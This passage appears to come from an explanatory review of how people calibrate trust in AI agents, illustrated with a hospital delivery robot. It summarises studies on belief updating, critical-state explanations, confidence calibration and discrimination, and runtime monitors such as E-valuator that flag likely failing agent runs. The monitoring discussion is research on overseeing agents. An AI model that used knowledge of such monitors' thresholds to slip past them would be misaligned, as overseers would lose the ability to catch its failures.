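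Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found a similarly weak response to evidence. Their 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant on ten trials of each of three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After each trial, participants saw the right answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

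This contrasts with older research on "algorithm aversion", in which people abandoned simple algorithms after seeing small mistakes. The difference may come from the tools or from the experiments. Participants in both 2026 studies saw ten results in a row and had little other information.

Estimates also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias because they think a rational person would start afresh. That standard seems too strict. If a robot often gets lost, a nurse has some reason to doubt its wristband scanning too, since the same company wrote both programs. How much one estimate should affect the next depends on how much the two abilities have in common. The experiment fixed the accuracies and gave participants no way to know how closely they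 were related.

People's estimates differed widely before they saw any results. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an estimate about 8 points higher. Two nurses could therefore see the same ten deliveries and still disagree about whether to use the robot.

### Reading a test result

Neither of these experiments gave people an upper bound, an interval or a statement such as "no failures in 299 deliveries". Research on appropriate reliance mostly examines whether people accept individual pieces of advice, so it gives little guidance on how a ward manager would read "at most 1%, with 95% confidence".

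The results above suggest that she might be too sceptical. Suppose she initially expects the robot to succeed half the time, and gives that expectation as much weight as two deliveries. After ten successes in a row, her estimate should be 92% by Bayes' rule. If she moved only half as far from 50%, it would be 71%. But she could make the opposite mistake and conclude from the ten successes that the robot never fails.

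The 2018 result is a reason to write a bound as a frequency, such as "at most 1 delivery in 100 will fail, or about two a day" for a hospital with 200 deliveries a day. But that experiment tested a plain accuracy figure, not a bound, so the hospital should ask a few nurses what they think the sentence means before printing it.

### Expecting the agent to fail where people would

People often have to guess how an agent will do on a task they have never seen it attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged. A program trained on the participants' responses predicted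 a revision 46% of the time when the language model's answer was wrong and 32% of the time when it was right.

People who saw a model answer a question revised their expectations of it, often wrongly. After seeing a model keep track of players who swap positions in a football match, they became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it then got wrong. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that participants predicted other people's answers well but were much worse at predicting those of language models.

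Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well these guesses matched the models' answers. GPT-4, the most capable, ranked first if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but last if they required 99% confidence, because people overestimated it. The scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however, and all eight models are now long out of date.

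*Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks that humans do. In its experiments, participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems from how hard the problems were for humans, even though the two were unrelated. Even after many observations, they did not fully correct this mistake. If so, a nurse who watches the robot weave through a crowd may assume that it can easily tell two patients apart, since any person could.

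Anthis and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea. If people expect failures on hard tasks, a failure on an easy one should put them off more. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures on easy diagrams did, however, lower people's stated opinion of AI's usefulness more than failures on hard ones. The pattern of failures was also easy to see, which may have made the tool seem predictable whether it failed on easy or hard diagrams.

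### Showing users the moments that matter

In most situations, it makes little difference what an agent does. A robot in an empty corridor can keep left or right, but when two patients share a surname, reading the wristband is essential. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing users what the agent does in situations of the second kind. They call a situation $s$ critical if

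$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the reward that follows from action $a$, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $t$ is a chosen limit. The best action must be worth much more than an average one.

Their first study used the video game Pong, with 72 people in six groups. One group was told only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". Each of the other groups saw a set of critical situations that was either sound or contained one kind of error. People trusted the policy significantly less if they saw it make a wrong move. Omitting an important situation hardly affected their ratings, which is worrying because a robot that hasn't learned that wristbands matter would leave them out. Almost half of the people who saw a sound set said they would still take control in a critical situation that the policy could handle.

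The second study compared two policies for a simulated car on a highway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once in 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once in 640 steps, failing in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical situations, random situations or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

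Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy. Counting crashes would have been a slow way to identify that policy, since reliably distinguishing two rates this close takes about 2,000 crashes per policy. The evidence is limited because the groups were small, nobody actually drove, and the difference in trust ratings, which favoured the better policy, was not statistically significant.

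### When more information does not help

There is good evidence for the common objection that information about an agent makes people use it more without making them use it better. Telling people that a program was only 50% accurate still increased their trust in its predictions. In the driving study, people who saw critical situations were less inclined to take control from either policy, including the worse one. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect. Twenty of their 22 studies tested novices, so experienced nurses might do better.

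The objection is strongest against information that is the same for every task. Nurses who see only a single accuracy figure have no reason to treat one delivery differently from another, so the figure can only lead them to use the robot more or less overall. Suppose the nurses in the table respond to a favourable test report by giving the robot ten more deliveries at night and ten more during visiting hours. The hospital gains $45 from the night deliveries and loses $200 from those during visiting hours.

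Critical situations helped because they showed where the two policies differed. Separate failure rates for night and visiting hours could help nurses in the same way. The hospital can check this by filling in the two-by-two table separately for nurses who have the rates and nurses who don't. If the rates don't improve nurses' choices, a rule that keeps the robot off the wards during the day is safer than giving nurses more information.

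### An agent's confidence in a single task

Even separate rates can't identify which night delivery will fail, so nurses also need a signal that varies from one delivery to the next, such as the robot's stated confidence. Calibration and discrimination make this signal useful. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so deliveries with 90% confidence succeed 90% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half; a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

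Suppose three hospital robots each make 1,000 deliveries, 800 easy and 200 hard. Each robot fails on 4 of the easy deliveries and 16 of the hard ones, an overall failure rate of 2%. The hospital breaks even at a failure rate of 1%, so nurses should use a robot only when its chance of success is at least 99%.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, easy deliveries | 98% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
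| Stated confidence, hard deliveries | 98% | 92% | 99.2% |
| Average calibration error (percentage points) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Result if nurses follow the 99% rule | 0 | $2,000 gained | $5,000 lost |

Robot A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never changes, so it can't help nurses decide which deliveries to give it. Robot C ranks deliveries as well as robot B does, but it is slightly overconfident, so nurses give it every delivery. A calibration error of 1.8 points would be excellent in most research on language models, but it is too large here because the decision depends on the difference between 99% and 92%. The hospital could correct for robot C's overconfidence by recording how often each stated figure proves right and moving the limit to 99.5%.

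Those records must also include enough trials. With 4 failures in 800 easy deliveries, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.1%, still just above the requirement.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent releases. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model's stated confidence can therefore move closer to its average success rate without becoming better at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

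### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. Part of its reward for each statement was

$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, an honest estimate earns the most. If the real chance is 20%, saying 20% earns 0.84 and saying 90% earns 0.35.

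In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the average calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that drop came from the agent learning to report lower confidence, which fell on average from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 5.7% would, like robot A, have had almost no calibration error.

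Training made the agent's high confidence early in a task a better sign that it would succeed. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with a 20% success rate across all attempts. Training did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to test whether the agent had learned to predict which attempts would fail, or only which tasks it tended to fail. In ALFWorld, training did not make the agent better at distinguishing these attempts, so the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks earlier. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent became better at distinguishing them, but only in the first few steps. A delivery robot with the ALFWorld result could warn nurses that it often fails on the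 route to one ward, but could not tell them that today's trip there will fail.

### Warnings while the agent works

Another program can monitor the agent instead. Developers often have a language model grade each step, but a low grade has no fixed meaning, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the grades into a warning with a limited false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs that ever trigger it.

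The method first needs a set of finished runs with known outcomes. From some of these, it learns to estimate how much better failure explains the grades so far than success does:

$$M_t=\frac{\Pr[\text{grades up to step } t \mid \text{the run fails}]}{\Pr[\text{grades up to step } t \mid \text{the run succeeds}]}.$$

If the estimate were exact, this ratio would be an e-value, and the limit from the betting game would apply. Since it isn't, the method sets the limit from data. It finds the highest ratio that each remaining successful run reached, then sets the limit so that few future successful runs should exceed it. The formula for a test without failures gives the number of successful runs needed for this step. Sadhuka and colleagues divide a total error of 5% into a permitted false-alarm rate of 4.5% and a 0.5% chance of setting the limit too low, which requires at least 116 successful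 runs.

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. The table shows the results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Warning based on | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 60% | 84% |
| Raw grades, with the limit set from data | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

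On the MATH problems, stopping each run at the first warning saved 16% of the computing but reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%. That is a poor choice if correct answers matter much more than computing time. Having a person check the run instead would avoid discarding good work.

The guarantee covers false alarms, not missed failures, although a tester can reverse the method to limit misses instead. It also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the limit. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be wrong. Suppose a robot fails on 2% of 10,000 deliveries, and its alarm catches half of the failures but also sounds on 5% of the successful deliveries. Nurses would receive 100 correct alarms and 490 false ones. If they respond by ignoring the alarms, they also miss the correct ones.
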